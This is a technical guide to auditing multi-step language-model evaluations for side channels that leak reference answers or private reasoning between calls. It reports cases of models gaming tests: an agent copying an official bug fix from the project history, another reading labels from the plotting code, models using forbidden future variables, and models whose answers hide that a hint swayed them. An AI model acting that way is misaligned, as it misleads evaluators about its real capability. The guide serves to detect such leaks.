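# Side-channel audits for multi-step language-model evaluations

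## What the audit has to show

An evaluation gives a language model a fixed set of tasks and scores its outputs. Many evaluations now use several model calls per task, with one call drafting an answer, another criticising the draft, and a third assigning the grade. A call is one request to a model, including everything sent and everything returned. A pipeline is an evaluation in which the output of one call feeds another. The harness is the software that builds the calls, runs them and collects the scores.

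A pipeline's score is meaningful only if each call received exactly what its designer intended. A side channel is an unplanned route by which other information reaches a call, such as a conversation history that the harness did not clear, a file that two calls can both open, or a question number that happens to follow the order of the answer key. A side-channel audit checks whether any such route is open and whether the information that came through it changed the results.

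Such an audit does not cover two related problems. The first is test data in the training set, which lets the model memorise the answers. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training and testing web-searching agents, calls this internal leakage and distinguishes it from external leakage, in which an agent finds the answers on the web during the test. The second is eavesdropping, the usual meaning of "side channel" in computer security, where an outsider guesses what a user is discussing from clues such as the size and timing of encrypted packets.

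### A solver, a checker and a judge

An example evaluation measures how well one model catches another's mistakes. It has 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and each letter is correct for 100 questions, so a model that always picks the same letter scores 25%. The harness makes three calls per question. The solver reads the question, works in private notes and writes a short public answer. The checker gets the question and the public answer and returns a verdict, "right" or "wrong". The judge uses the reference answer to determine whether the solver was right, and gives the checker a point if the verdict agrees.

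The checker's payload, meaning the exact content that the harness sends to the model in that call, may therefore contain the checker's instructions, the question with its options, and the public answer. It must not contain the reference answer, which is the target, meaning the information that must not reach an intermediate call. It must not contain the solver's private notes either. The solver never had the reference answer, but its notes contain remarks like "torn between B and C, going with C", which give the checker a lot of evidence about whether C is right without any checking.

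Suppose a checker with only its permitted inputs gives the correct verdict on 280 of 400 questions, or 70%. A mistake in the harness then gives it the reference answer on 100 questions, and it uses that answer every time. It now gets all 100 right instead of about 70, so the total rises to about 310 and the reported accuracy to about 77.5%. The 30 or so extra correct verdicts don't look odd, because each consists of one word and perhaps a sentence of sensible justification, which a capable model can easily write for a conclusion it already has.

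The checker's verdict may not mention the answer key even when the key influenced it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 four-option questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which produce thinking text before they answer, and added hints to the prompts. Where a hint had changed the model's answer, a keyword search found some acknowledgement of it in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only about 28.6% of the answer text. Keyword searches are crude, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, but the gap here is nearly 60 points. An auditor who reads only the checker's verdicts would miss most such cases, and a commercial model's provider may not release the raw thinking text.

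A leak can also inflate the baseline's results. Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested whether a model repairs a rejected recipe request more often when the error response carries structured suggestions than when it carries a plain-English diagnosis. In an early version the two did about equally well because of two leaks, which would have reversed the paper's main conclusion. The plain-English message already contained the fix, down to the brand of flour, and the test script pasted the experimenters' own notes on what counts as success into every prompt. They found the notes only after repairing the messages failed to widen the gap as expected. After both repairs, the structured suggestions succeeded 96.7% and 86.7% of the time on two Anthropic models, against 60.0% and 46.7% for the plain diagnosis. On a third model the difference stayed within the noise of 30 attempts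 per condition. Because the leaks had raised the baseline, an auditor checking only for suspiciously good results from the new method would have had no reason to look for them.

### When the checker's words match the solver's notes

An auditor who suspects a leak may start by comparing the solver's private notes with the checker's justifications. One of the 400 questions asks how long a sample of cobalt-60 takes to fall to an eighth of its initial activity. The solver's notes contain the line "3 × 5.27 = 15.8 years", and the checker's justification contains the same product. The auditor then has to determine whether the checker had access to the notes.

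The harness may have left the solver's notes in the checker's conversation, which is direct access and breaks the rules. The solver may instead have put its working into the public answer ("C, three half-lives"). In that case the notes did shape the checker's words, but through a message that the rules let the checker read. Or the model may have known the half-life of cobalt-60 from its training and multiplied it by three, in which case nothing that mattered passed between the calls.

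Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model that plays both a proposer and a verifier, roles similar to the solver and the checker. A mask inside the model blocked the verifier from reading the proposer's private text, but a search for shared four-item sequences of text still reported 84% leakage. Lorup read the matches and found them mostly innocent, because the two roles had reached the same formulas and facts while working on the same problem. However, a test that swapped the private text and rescored the verifier's words did find influence through the public message. This influence travelled through internal activations that the two roles share. Separate API calls don't share activations, and in the three-call example the wording of the public answer is the only permitted way for the private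 text to influence the checker.

To distinguish these explanations, the auditor has to inspect the checker's input and vary it, because overlap between texts is not enough. A record of the checker's payload shows whether it contained the notes. If the checker still produces the 15.8 when given only the question, independent derivation is enough to explain the match. If the auditor swaps the notes for different ones while keeping the public answer fixed, any systematic change in the checker's verdicts must have come through a route other than the public answer. Whether influence through the public answer is acceptable depends on the information policy, the written list of what each call may and may not receive. An evaluator who wants no such influence can restrict the public answer to a single letter.

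### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), computer scientists at SRI International, described the requirement behind that last test in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They wanted a simple way to state what a secure computer system must prevent. They call one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands changes what the second group sees. SRI still explains the idea in much the same way, with "security domains" in place of groups of users.

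Formally, they model the system as a machine that receives a sequence $w$ of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. Write $\text{out}(w,u)$ for what user $u$ sees after the sequence $w$, and $\text{purge}_G(w)$ for the same sequence with every command by a member of group $G$ struck out. Then $G$ does not interfere with group $G'$ if

$$\text{out}(w,u) = \text{out}(\text{purge}_G(w),u)$$

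for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$. Delete everything that $G$ did, run the machine again, and nobody in $G'$ can notice.

A security policy is then a set of such assertions. It can allow two groups to communicate through one named channel, provided everything they do outside that channel is noninterfering. Here, the solver may influence the checker only by publishing an answer, so deleting the rest of the solver's activity must not change the verdict. The judge's reference answer has no permitted channel to the checker.

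In an audit it is usually easier to change a forbidden input than to delete it. Let $a$ stand for everything the checker may receive on a question, $s$ for everything it may not, and $V(a,s)$ for its verdict. Noninterference requires

$$V(a,s) = V(a,s')$$

for every $a$ and every pair of values $s$ and $s'$. Where replies vary from run to run, the two verdicts need only have the same probability distribution. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, define noninterference for evaluation verdicts in this way, though the inputs they rule out are incidental details of a run rather than secrets.

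Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside what a user can infer from information that the user is entitled to have. The audit has the same limit. Noninterference still holds if a checker works out the cobalt question for itself, or infers from a hesitantly worded public answer that the solver was unsure. A search for leaks will not find the hesitant wording, so an evaluator who objects to it has to change the rule about public answers.

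### Why it takes two runs

When the solver answered C, the reference answer is C, and the checker's verdict was "right", the log of that question doesn't show whether the checker consulted the answer key or reasoned its way to the verdict. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what verdict the checker would have given if the key had read A, which only a different run can show.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish requirements on individual executions from requirements on whole sets of executions, which they call hyperproperties. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a requirement on individual executions, so a single log with a file read followed by a network write refutes it. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one execution is acceptable depends on which other executions the system can produce. A hyperproperty is "k-safety" if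 every violation shows up in at most k finite executions. The case of two goes back to Terauchi and Aiken, who described a 2-safety property as one that two finite traces can refute. Bounite and Iklassov observe that noninterference for verdicts is 2-safety whenever the model server is deterministic, since one pair of runs with different verdicts refutes it.

Clarkson and Schneider also prove that checking a k-safety requirement on a system reduces to checking an ordinary safety requirement on k copies of the system side by side. A paired run does this in practice. The harness replays a question with the saved public answer, changes one piece of forbidden information, and stores the two verdicts as one record. In the example, it might change the reference answer in the judge's file from C to A. The audit has to compare the checker's verdicts rather than the judge's scores, which should change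 because the judge is supposed to use the reference answer.

A single log showing the private notes in the checker's payload proves a breach of the information policy, whether or not the checker used them. An audit therefore has to check both whether forbidden content arrived and whether it had any effect. A pair of runs can refute noninterference, but no number of matching pairs can prove it, because the requirement covers every value that the forbidden input could take.

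### Influence and the floor

How much difference a forbidden input makes is a matter of counting. Influence is the share of cases whose verdict differs between two runs that differ in one chosen thing. In the notation of Bounite and Iklassov, lightly simplified,

$$I(n,n') = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathbf{1}\{y(c,n) \neq y(c,n')\}$$

Here $y(c,n)$ is the verdict on case $c$ when the chosen variable has the value $n$, and $C$ is the set of cases that produced a usable verdict in both runs. The term in braces is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they agree.

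Language models behind an API often give different replies to identical requests, so a measured influence has to be compared with a floor, the influence between two runs that are identical in everything the evaluator sets. If the evaluator runs the checker twice over the 400 questions with nothing changed, and 24 verdicts differ, the floor is 24/400, or 6%. A third run, with the reference answers in the judge's file altered, differs from the first in 70 verdicts, an influence of 17.5%. The excess over the floor is 46 verdicts, or 11.5 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce with 400 questions. This shows that information is leaking, though not by which route. If the altered run had differed in only 30 verdicts, the six extra would not have been evidence of a leak.

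Real floors can be higher than this. Bounite and Iklassov reran a 400-case security benchmark through Google's production API without altering anything, and 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. On their own deterministic server the floor was zero, so they could trace 59 changed verdicts out of 400 to the only thing that differed, a seed in the Python interpreter.

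Counting changed verdicts also shows errors and corrections that cancel out in an accuracy score. If 40 of the 70 changed verdicts went from correct to incorrect and 30 went the other way, accuracy falls by only 10 questions, or 2.5 points, and most readers would take that for noise.

However, an influence no higher than the floor does not show that the forbidden input has no effect. Bounite and Iklassov give an example that also applies to the checker. Suppose that on some question the checker returns "right" 50% of the time under one reference answer and 60% of the time under another. Two runs under the original reference answer disagree with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. One run under each disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.5. The influence therefore equals the floor even though the forbidden input has a real effect. Detecting such an effect takes repeated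 runs under each value of the input and a comparison of how often each verdict occurs.

### The order of the steps

1. Write the information policy for every call. Without it nobody can say whether a given item in a payload is a leak.
2. Record the full payload of every call and compare it with the policy. Forbidden text that turns up here needs no statistics.
3. Test the known routes one at a time: state, which is anything that survives from one call or run and can affect a later one; shared stores, such as files, caches and databases that several calls can read and at least one can write; identifiers and API metadata; random seeds and the order of items.
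4. Replace the forbidden inputs themselves and measure the influence on the protected verdicts against the floor. This can catch a route that nobody thought to test, though it will not name the route.
5. Work out what a clean result supports. That depends on whether the audit would have noticed a leak, so the evaluator opens one on purpose and checks that the tests find it.
6. If the audit fails, report which call received what, by which route, and which scores it touched.

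## Setting the rules for each call and recording what it received

The information policy is a table. Each row is a call, each column is an item of information that exists somewhere in the pipeline, and each cell contains "allowed", "forbidden" or "only as", followed by the form in which the item may arrive. The evaluator should fill it in before the first run, because someone who has already seen the results will be tempted to reclassify an awkward leak as a permitted input. For the solver, checker and judge it could look like this:

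| Call | Question and options | Solver's private notes | Solver's public answer | Reference answer | Checker's verdict | Material from other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | allowed | allowed (writes them) | allowed (writes it) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Checker | allowed | forbidden | only as the final answer text, at most 30 words | forbidden | allowed (writes it) | forbidden |
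| Judge | allowed | forbidden | only as the chosen letter | allowed | only as "right" or "wrong" | forbidden |

The "only as" cells need the most thought. If the checker's cell for the public answer contained only "allowed", a harness could forward the solver's entire reply, including its reasoning, without breaking the rule. A fixed form and a 30-word limit let a script test the rule on every payload. The judge gets only the verdict because a well-argued justification might lead it to accept an answer that doesn't match the reference.

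Any item without a column counts as forbidden. If the harness turns out to send the checker a question number or the name of the solver's model, the evaluator either removes that item or adds a column for it and decides which calls may receive it. The finished table belongs where no call can read it, because it names the material that the calls must not find.

### Routes into a call

A forbidden item can reach a call in several ways, and the auditor has to go through them for every row of the policy. These are the main ones for the checker, with an example of how each could give away the answer:

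| Route | How the answer could reach the checker | Does the payload show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | A template inserts the question's whole database record, answer included | Yes |
| Conversation history | The solver's notes are still in the conversation | Yes, unless the provider stores the conversation |
| Tool descriptions and results | A search tool returns a page from the answer key | Yes |
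| Error messages | The harness rejects a badly formatted verdict with "expected: right" | Yes, in the payload of the retry |
| Files | The checker has a file tool, and the key is in the same folder | Only once the checker opens the file |
| Identifiers | Question codes end in the number of the correct option, as in "q017-3" | Yes, but the code looks harmless |
| Order | The questions are in order of correct letter, and the checker sees their numbers | Only across many payloads |
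| Timing | The harness sends correctly solved questions first, and each payload has a timestamp | Only across many payloads |

A complete log of payloads is enough to check prompt text, history, tool results and error messages. The other routes need separate tests, because each payload can look clean by itself.

Auditors who look only at a pipeline's final output miss most of this. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested teams of agents on 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each task came with a store of private fields and a list of the few it required. They define seven channels (final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files) and measured leakage on the three they considered central. Private fields that the task didn't require appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories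 and 68.8% of messages between agents. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that contained no unnecessary private data.

El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that an audit of final outputs misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is a share of all runs, calculated by subtracting the 27.2% with a leak in the final output from the 68.9% with a leak on any of the three channels. The audit misses about 60% of the runs that leaked. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from the same period, and newer models may behave differently.

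The rates also depend on how the researchers wrote their rules. In one passage, El Yagoubi and colleagues allow a field to appear in messages between agents but not in saved files, while their table of definitions treats all data in the private store as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under the stricter rule, an agent commits a violation by passing on a field the next agent needs. An evaluator who fills in the cells one by one has to settle such cases before counting anything.

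### Rules in published systems

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a framework that checks whether agents stay within their permissions, around one machine-readable file per task. The file contains the user's goal, the agents' roles and prompts, the available tools, the access rules, the rules on which agent may contact which, and the checkpoints for grading. The agents get only the goal, their own role prompt and their tools. After the run ends, the framework loads the hidden rules and applies them to an append-only log, where software can add entries but not change old ones. The agents therefore can't adjust their behaviour to the rules, and evaluators can rescore an old run under corrected rules without rerunning the agents.

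For each role, the annotators sorted every tool into required, forbidden or unnecessary. The 210 tasks yielded 11,586 entries: 1,789 required, 5,861 forbidden and 3,936 unnecessary. The scoring penalty for a forbidden tool is twice that for an unnecessary one. The same grading would suit an information policy, because a reference answer in the checker's payload can invalidate the result, while a stray run date probably can't.

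When a task has no communication rules, HarnessAudit lets specialist agents talk only to the coordinator. On a scale where 1 means no violations, multi-agent runs scored 0.84 for contacting only permitted agents and 0.58 for sharing only permitted information. This is a good reason to write "only as" cells, because a policy that merely lets the solver contact the checker would miss the more common breach, sharing forbidden information.

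Using one file for both the run and the audit is risky because the grading checkpoints sit next to the goal, so the harness has to select the permitted fields by name. In Canedo and Chethan's recipe experiment, the leaked notes were a field of the task record that the script copied along with the task description.

#### Rules based on time

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, base their rules on when information becomes available. Their agents build models that predict whether a hospital patient will die during the stay. Each task fixes a prediction time $t_{\text{pred}}$ and gives every variable $j$ a label

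$$A_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $t_j$ is the time at which the variable becomes known. One task uses 430,731 real admissions from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, and sets the prediction time at 24 hours after admission. Early laboratory results are therefore allowed, but the length of the stay and the list of procedures are not, because nobody knows them yet.

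A variable computed from others gets the minimum of its sources' labels, so one forbidden source makes it forbidden. If the agent hasn't declared a variable's sources, the variable fails. The checker's policy needs the same rule. Suppose the harness gives each question a difficulty rating, computed from how many earlier models matched the reference answer. The rating derives from the reference answer, so the checker may not have it, even though the name "difficulty" sounds harmless.

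Bao and colleagues tested whether checking column names is enough to catch a leak. They renamed the forbidden columns, for instance changing length of stay to "severity_index", and left the data unchanged. A filter with a list of suspicious names had caught the leak in 10 of 10 runs before the renaming and caught it in none afterward, while the check on sources still caught it in all 10. The source check relies on what the agent declares, so a false declaration would get through. Clinical experts have also not yet confirmed the labels for the real hospital data.

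On the MIMIC-IV data, the forbidden variables inflated the models' AUROC by only 0.07 but their AUPRC by 0.38. AUROC, a common measure, is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. AUPRC is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare. An auditor who waited for a suspicious jump in AUROC might not have investigated.

Liu and colleagues hid the rules, while Bao and colleagues measured what happens when the prompt states them. In September 2026, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose a forbidden variable in 10 of 10 runs when the prompt just asked for the highest score. When the prompt told them to predict at admission and use no later information, neither chose one in 10 runs, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. A month earlier, the older DeepSeek V3 had used forbidden variables in 9 of 10 runs despite the instruction,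 and GPT-4o in 4 of 10, but the raw logs of those runs no longer exist.

An instruction not to use certain material is therefore worth including when a call has tools that could fetch it, but it is a poor substitute for blocking access. It can also backfire, because a prompt such as "ignore the reference answer in the metadata" reveals the answer's location to the checker.

### Recording the payload

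A harness usually fills in a template, assembles a list of messages and passes the list to an adapter for the provider, which produces the request sent over the network. Each stage can add something, so the auditor needs the final request, including the system text, tool descriptions, attachments and settings.

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, for example, keeps the stages apart in its logs. Its *inspect_ai.event* reference lists what the log holds for each model call, including the messages, tools, settings and whether the reply came from a cache. The raw request and response have a separate field. By default, Inspect fills that field only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error, according to its *Log Files* page.

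The example evaluation makes 1,200 calls. If one model plays all three roles, the first few calls may all be the solver's, and the log would then contain no raw checker requests. Inspect's `--log-model-api` option keeps every raw request, so an audit should switch it on.

Inspect always records the list of messages, which is close to the payload but not necessarily identical to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* page describes a setting that makes the OpenAI adapter label earlier assistant messages as commentary or final answer. Those labels are harmless, but an adapter could add a file name or a run title in the same way. The institute's *Model APIs* page makes returning the raw request optional for people who connect their own model, so a custom adapter may not record it. In NVIDIA's *model call capture* documentation, the call data attached to a run omits the raw payloads,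 which are stored separately. Someone who archives only the run records loses the payloads that the audit needs.

Each stored payload should include the call's role, the question, the time and the attempt number. Retries need their own entries because a retry often includes an error message that the first attempt did not. No call in the pipeline must have access to the log, because it contains the judge's payloads, which include all 400 reference answers.

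Even a complete log shows the request only as it left the harness. The provider's servers then turn the request into the text that the model reads, and they may add their own instructions, the results of tools that the provider runs, such as web search, or earlier messages that the request refers to only by an identifier. The auditor can't read these additions, but can make them less likely by sending the full conversation in each request and switching off the provider's tools. If the provider's count of input tokens is well above the auditor's own estimate, the provider may have added text. Keeping the provider's identifier for each request lets the evaluator ask the provider about a specific call. Inspect logs these identifiers for several large providers, except in batch mode.

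### Searching for the target

The auditor now has 400 checker payloads, or more with retries, and a list of things that should not be in them. The search goes from exact copies to disguised ones:

1. Exact match. Search for the forbidden text as the harness stores it, such as each line of the solver's notes and each record in the answer file.
2. Normalised match. Convert both sides to lower case, strip punctuation and formatting, collapse spaces and line breaks, replace look-alike characters with standard ones and write numbers in one way, so that "15.80" matches "15.8". Then search again.
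3. Re-encodings. Convert the target into the other forms that software commonly uses and search for each. For an answer of C these include the text of option C, the position 3 (or 2, where a program counts from zero) and the letter in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, where it becomes "Qw==".

The same letters can be encoded in three different ways inside a longer piece of Base64 text, depending on where they start. It is easier to find stretches of a payload that look like Base64, decode them and search the result than to search for each encoded form.

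A one-letter target is hard to search for at any step, because all 400 payloads contain a "C" among the options. Searching for the letter together with a label such as "answer", "correct" or "gold" helps. A better method is to use a canary, a unique random string that the evaluator puts into a forbidden source to reveal leaks. In the example, every record in the answer file and every set of private notes would get its own canary. A canary in a checker payload could only have come from one of those sources, whereas the checker could have worked out "3 × 5.27 = 15.8" for itself. Canaries miss some leaks, such as when a faulty template copies only the answer field and leaves out the canary.

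For that case the auditor can compare payloads without calling the model or paying API fees. The harness builds the checker's 400 requests from the saved public answers, first with the real answer key and then with every letter in the key shifted by one. The two sets should be identical except for fields that are expected to vary, such as timestamps. Any other difference means the key affects what the harness sends, however the answers are encoded. The comparison can't detect an answer that the checker later fetches with a tool.

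Leaks can also be fragments or paraphrases. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that get agents to reveal private data, and found that exact matching undercounted the useful information attackers obtained. Agents that looked things up in a document store leaked often, but usually only part of what they had retrieved. The checker therefore needs to search for individual sentences and distinctive phrases from the notes, since a search for the whole text would miss an excerpt.

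### An error message with the answer in it

The recipe experiment is also a good test of the limits of string search. After Canedo and Chethan removed the fixes from their plain-English error messages, those messages gave only the diagnosis, for instance that the recipe needed a specific certified brand of gluten-free flour. The brand's name appeared only in the structured suggestions.

They then wrote a script to keep the answers from reappearing. It reads the correct fixes from the tables that the recipe checker uses, such as its list of approved brands, and adds a hand-made list of giveaways that a capable model would recognise, such as the scaling ratio "1.625" or the worked example "11 eggs". It scans every task field the model can see and stops with an error if it finds any of these fixes or giveaways, so a team can run it automatically before each evaluation. Taking the targets from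 the grading code is a sound idea because the search list then updates when the definition of a correct answer changes.

Some messages still revealed the answer without stating it. One warned that a meringue should not contain a chemical leavener like baking powder, which implied that the baking powder should be removed. Models succeeded in all 9 attempts with that message and all 9 with the structured suggestion. In a scaling task, the message gave the current amount and the ratio, and the models multiplied them. They succeeded in 8 of 9 attempts with the plain message and 6 of 9 with the structured suggestion.

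Canedo and Chethan deliberately left these messages in, reasoning that an honest error message does narrow down the solution. Their reasoning is defensible, but whether to allow such messages is a policy decision for the evaluator, which no search can settle. They acknowledge that terser messages would have widened the gap between the two conditions and more detailed ones would have narrowed it. The same question comes up in the example whenever the checker's reply is malformed. A notice that lists both permitted verdicts is fine, but one that contains only the expected verdict reveals the answer.

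### Transcript review by a model

A string search needs a string to look for. Sometimes the evaluator can't predict the form that the answer will take, particularly if agents can browse files and run programs. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had language models read the full record of each run and rate it for four kinds of flaw. One of them, access to the correct answer, uses this scale:

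- 0: the agent does not appear able to reach the answer, and any attempts fail.
- 1: the agent reaches content that the designers did not intend, but it is unclear whether the content helps.
- 2: the agent reaches forbidden content, which is not enough to pass the task.
- 3: the agent reaches the answer directly and passes because of it.

The scale combines two questions that a side-channel audit keeps separate: whether forbidden content arrived and whether it changed the result. A checker that received the reference answer and ignored it would score 2, even though the policy breach is as clear as in a case that scores 3. Mohl and colleagues count scores of 2 or more as violations, which is the right threshold for a breach.

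They developed the prompts on one set of transcripts and then froze them for testing on another. Besides the transcript, the reviewing model gets the expected answer and a reference solution where the benchmark has them. Five people graded transcripts on the same scale. Because violations are rare, they graded similar numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, as far as these were available, and then weighted the results to match the full set. For access to the answer they checked 333 of 1,081 transcripts, with these results:

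| Reviewing model | Share of violations found (sensitivity) | Share of clean transcripts passed (specificity) | Share of flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Flag from either model | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The human grades are an imperfect standard. The graders of the test set could see the models' ratings, which may have biased their own grades towards those ratings, and they often reasonably disagreed about what counts as a violation. Mohl and colleagues made no special effort to optimise the prompts and regard the results as a lower bound.

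The usefulness of such a reviewer depends on how common leaks are. If the rates for GPT-5.4 held for the 400 checker transcripts and the reference answer had reached 100 of them, the reviewer would correctly flag about 70 and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 300, so most of its flags would be correct. At the same rates, if the answer had reached only 4 transcripts, the reviewer would flag about 3 of them along with about 63 clean ones. Someone would have to read 66 transcripts to find 3 leaks, which is still much less work than reading all 400.

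Some of its finds would have been hard to get any other way. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments. GPT-5.4 and the human grader both rated that transcript 3. In a task from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the agent was supposed to run a series of programs and read the labels off the final plot, but it read them in the plotting code without running the programs. A search list drawn up in advance probably would not have included either route.

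Many of the false alarms occurred because the reviewers did not know what the benchmark allowed. In one conversation from Tau2, a simulated customer-service test, the customer told the agent which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 mistook this message for a leak and gave the conversation a 3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader gave it a 0. In CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to break into websites, the reviewers flagged almost every run, probably because looking for hidden information is the task. Giving the reviewer the information policy's row for the call under review should prevent some of these mistakes, though Mohl and colleagues did not test this.

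Missed leaks are the more serious problem. To create clear violations for developing the prompts, Mohl and colleagues put the correct solution in the agent's system text, sometimes with an instruction not to reveal it. They then removed that text from what the reviewer saw. Every agent had the solution, but the transcripts rarely showed this clearly. Many agents worked through the task in good faith, and some failed with their own solutions. A reviewer of the example pipeline should therefore get the complete payload along with the checker's reply.

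## Checking that state is reset between calls

A payload log shows what the harness sent, but a call can also start with state that the harness, provider or test environment kept from earlier calls. In the example, the checker should begin question 17 with only its instructions, the question and the public answer. If it also has the solver's conversation about question 17 or its own verdicts on the previous 16 questions, state that the information policy forbids has carried over.

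### Where state survives

The simplest place is the harness's own memory. Most APIs take a conversation as a list of messages, and a programmer who creates that list in the wrong place will keep adding to it. This Python function has a well-known mistake:

```python
def ask(prompt, history=[]):
    history.append({"role": "user", "content": prompt})
    reply = send(history)
    history.append({"role": "assistant", "content": reply})
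    return reply
```

Python creates the empty list once, when it reads the function definition, rather than each time the function runs. If all three roles use `ask`, the checker's call on question 2 contains everything the judge received on question 1, including the reference answer. Nothing crashes and the verdicts look normal, but the mistake is visible in the payload log because the request contains the whole list.

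Providers can also store the conversation themselves. By default, OpenAI stores every reply from its Responses API, the interface it recommends for conversations, and a later request can continue the exchange by including the reply's identifier. The payload then contains only the new message and an opaque identifier. Google's Interactions API works the same way, and Google intends to launch all its new models and features there, so harnesses that test Gemini will increasingly use it.

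Storage alone is harmless, since nothing stored reaches a new call until the harness sends an identifier. If the harness sends one by accident, the mistake is hard to detect from the model's behaviour. When a request continues from an earlier call, OpenAI drops that call's instructions, as its reference page *Compact a response* explains, and Google drops the earlier tools, system instruction and generation settings. A checker chained to the solver's reply would therefore follow its own instructions and return ordinary one-word verdicts, even though it could see the solver's conversation. The token count is a better clue, because OpenAI bills every earlier message in the chain as input. A 300-token payload might come back with a reported input of 2,000 tokens.

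An evaluator can set `store` to false on each request. OpenAI does this automatically for organisations with its zero-data-retention arrangement, but it still keeps some of their data, including conversation objects and uploaded files, until the customer deletes it.

#### Encrypted reasoning

APIs often return an encrypted copy of a reasoning model's thinking instead of the raw text, and the harness sends this copy back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. OpenAI's Responses API returns these encrypted items by default, and each of Claude's thinking blocks carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. In the example, the solver's private notes may exist only in encrypted form. If the harness forwards the solver's complete reply instead of only the answer text, the checker receives the notes in a form that a string search can't detect.

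The encrypted copy of a model's reasoning can carry state between sessions. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found that reasoning from one session could influence the output of a new session on a different account, although it usually had no visible effect.

Anthropic has since restricted this. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 accept a thinking block only with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The same rule covers several slightly older models for accounts created since August 31, 2026. By default, the API rejects a request that breaks the rule, and the error shows an auditor that the harness moved reasoning where it didn't belong. In batch mode, the default is instead to drop the offending blocks and let the request go through, so the harness gets no error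 unless it requests one.

The rule also doesn't stop every leak. It applies only to changes in the earlier conversation, so a harness can still leak the solver's reasoning by leaving that conversation intact and adding the checker's question at the end. The auditor should treat any encrypted reasoning in a checker payload as a breach, unless it comes from an earlier turn of the same checker call.

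#### Memory, containers and test environments

Some chat products remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next. An evaluator who tests through such a product instead of the API can't see the remembered text, because the product assembles the prompt on the provider's side. The remedy is to create an account for the test and switch memory off.

Models that write code usually run it in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* starts a new container for each request unless the harness passes back an earlier one's identifier. Files remain in a reused container, and in newer versions of the tool Python variables can too. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* has an automatic mode that reuses a running container whenever the model's context includes an earlier code call. If the solver's conversation leaks to the checker in this mode, the checker can also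 open files the solver saved, such as its working in `notes.txt`.

These are the documented defaults in late 2026:

| What the provider keeps | For how long | What brings it into a new call |
|---|---|---|
| Response (OpenAI) | 30 days | The field `previous_response_id` |
| Conversation object (OpenAI) | Until the customer deletes it | The field `conversation` |
| Interaction (Google) | 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier | The field `previous_interaction_id` |
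| Code container (OpenAI) | 20 minutes after its last use | Its identifier, or an earlier code call in the context |
| Code container (Anthropic) | 30 days after its creation | Its identifier, in the field `container` |

The right-hand column also lists the fields to search for. None of them should appear in a checker payload, and no container identifier should appear under two calls that the policy separates.

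In agent evaluations, state can also persist in the simulated environment, such as a code repository or an online shop's database. Anthropic points out that agents modify this environment as they work. If one agent refunds an order and the harness doesn't restore the database, the next agent given the same task will find the order already refunded.

### Starting each call fresh

The first check, which also works as a repair, is to start a new operating-system process for every call, with an empty message list, a new network connection, a new container and no identifiers from earlier calls. For the test, the auditor uses the saved public answers to build each of the 400 checker payloads in its own process, then compares them with the payloads from the normal run. They should match except for timestamps. The `ask` function above would fail because its normal payloads grow with every call and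 the fresh ones don't. As with the shifted answer key, the comparison incurs no API fees.

The network connection matters because OpenAI's WebSocket mode, which keeps one connection open for many requests, holds recent replies in that connection's memory.

Starting a new process does not clear state stored outside it. If the harness saves the last response identifier in a settings file and reads the file at startup, all 400 new processes will load a saved identifier. Account memory and replies saved on disk also persist between processes.

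### Fingerprinting the environment

Next, the harness records the state of the environment before and after each question. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, for every file the call could open and every table in any database. It also records the environment variables, the software versions and a list of running programs.

To check that state was reset, the audit compares the fingerprint from the start of one question with the fingerprint from the start of the next. Any difference means that the restore step missed something. The fingerprints from before and after a single question will often differ, because an agent is supposed to change things, but the "after" fingerprint helps find the cause of a failed reset by showing which question first changed the file.

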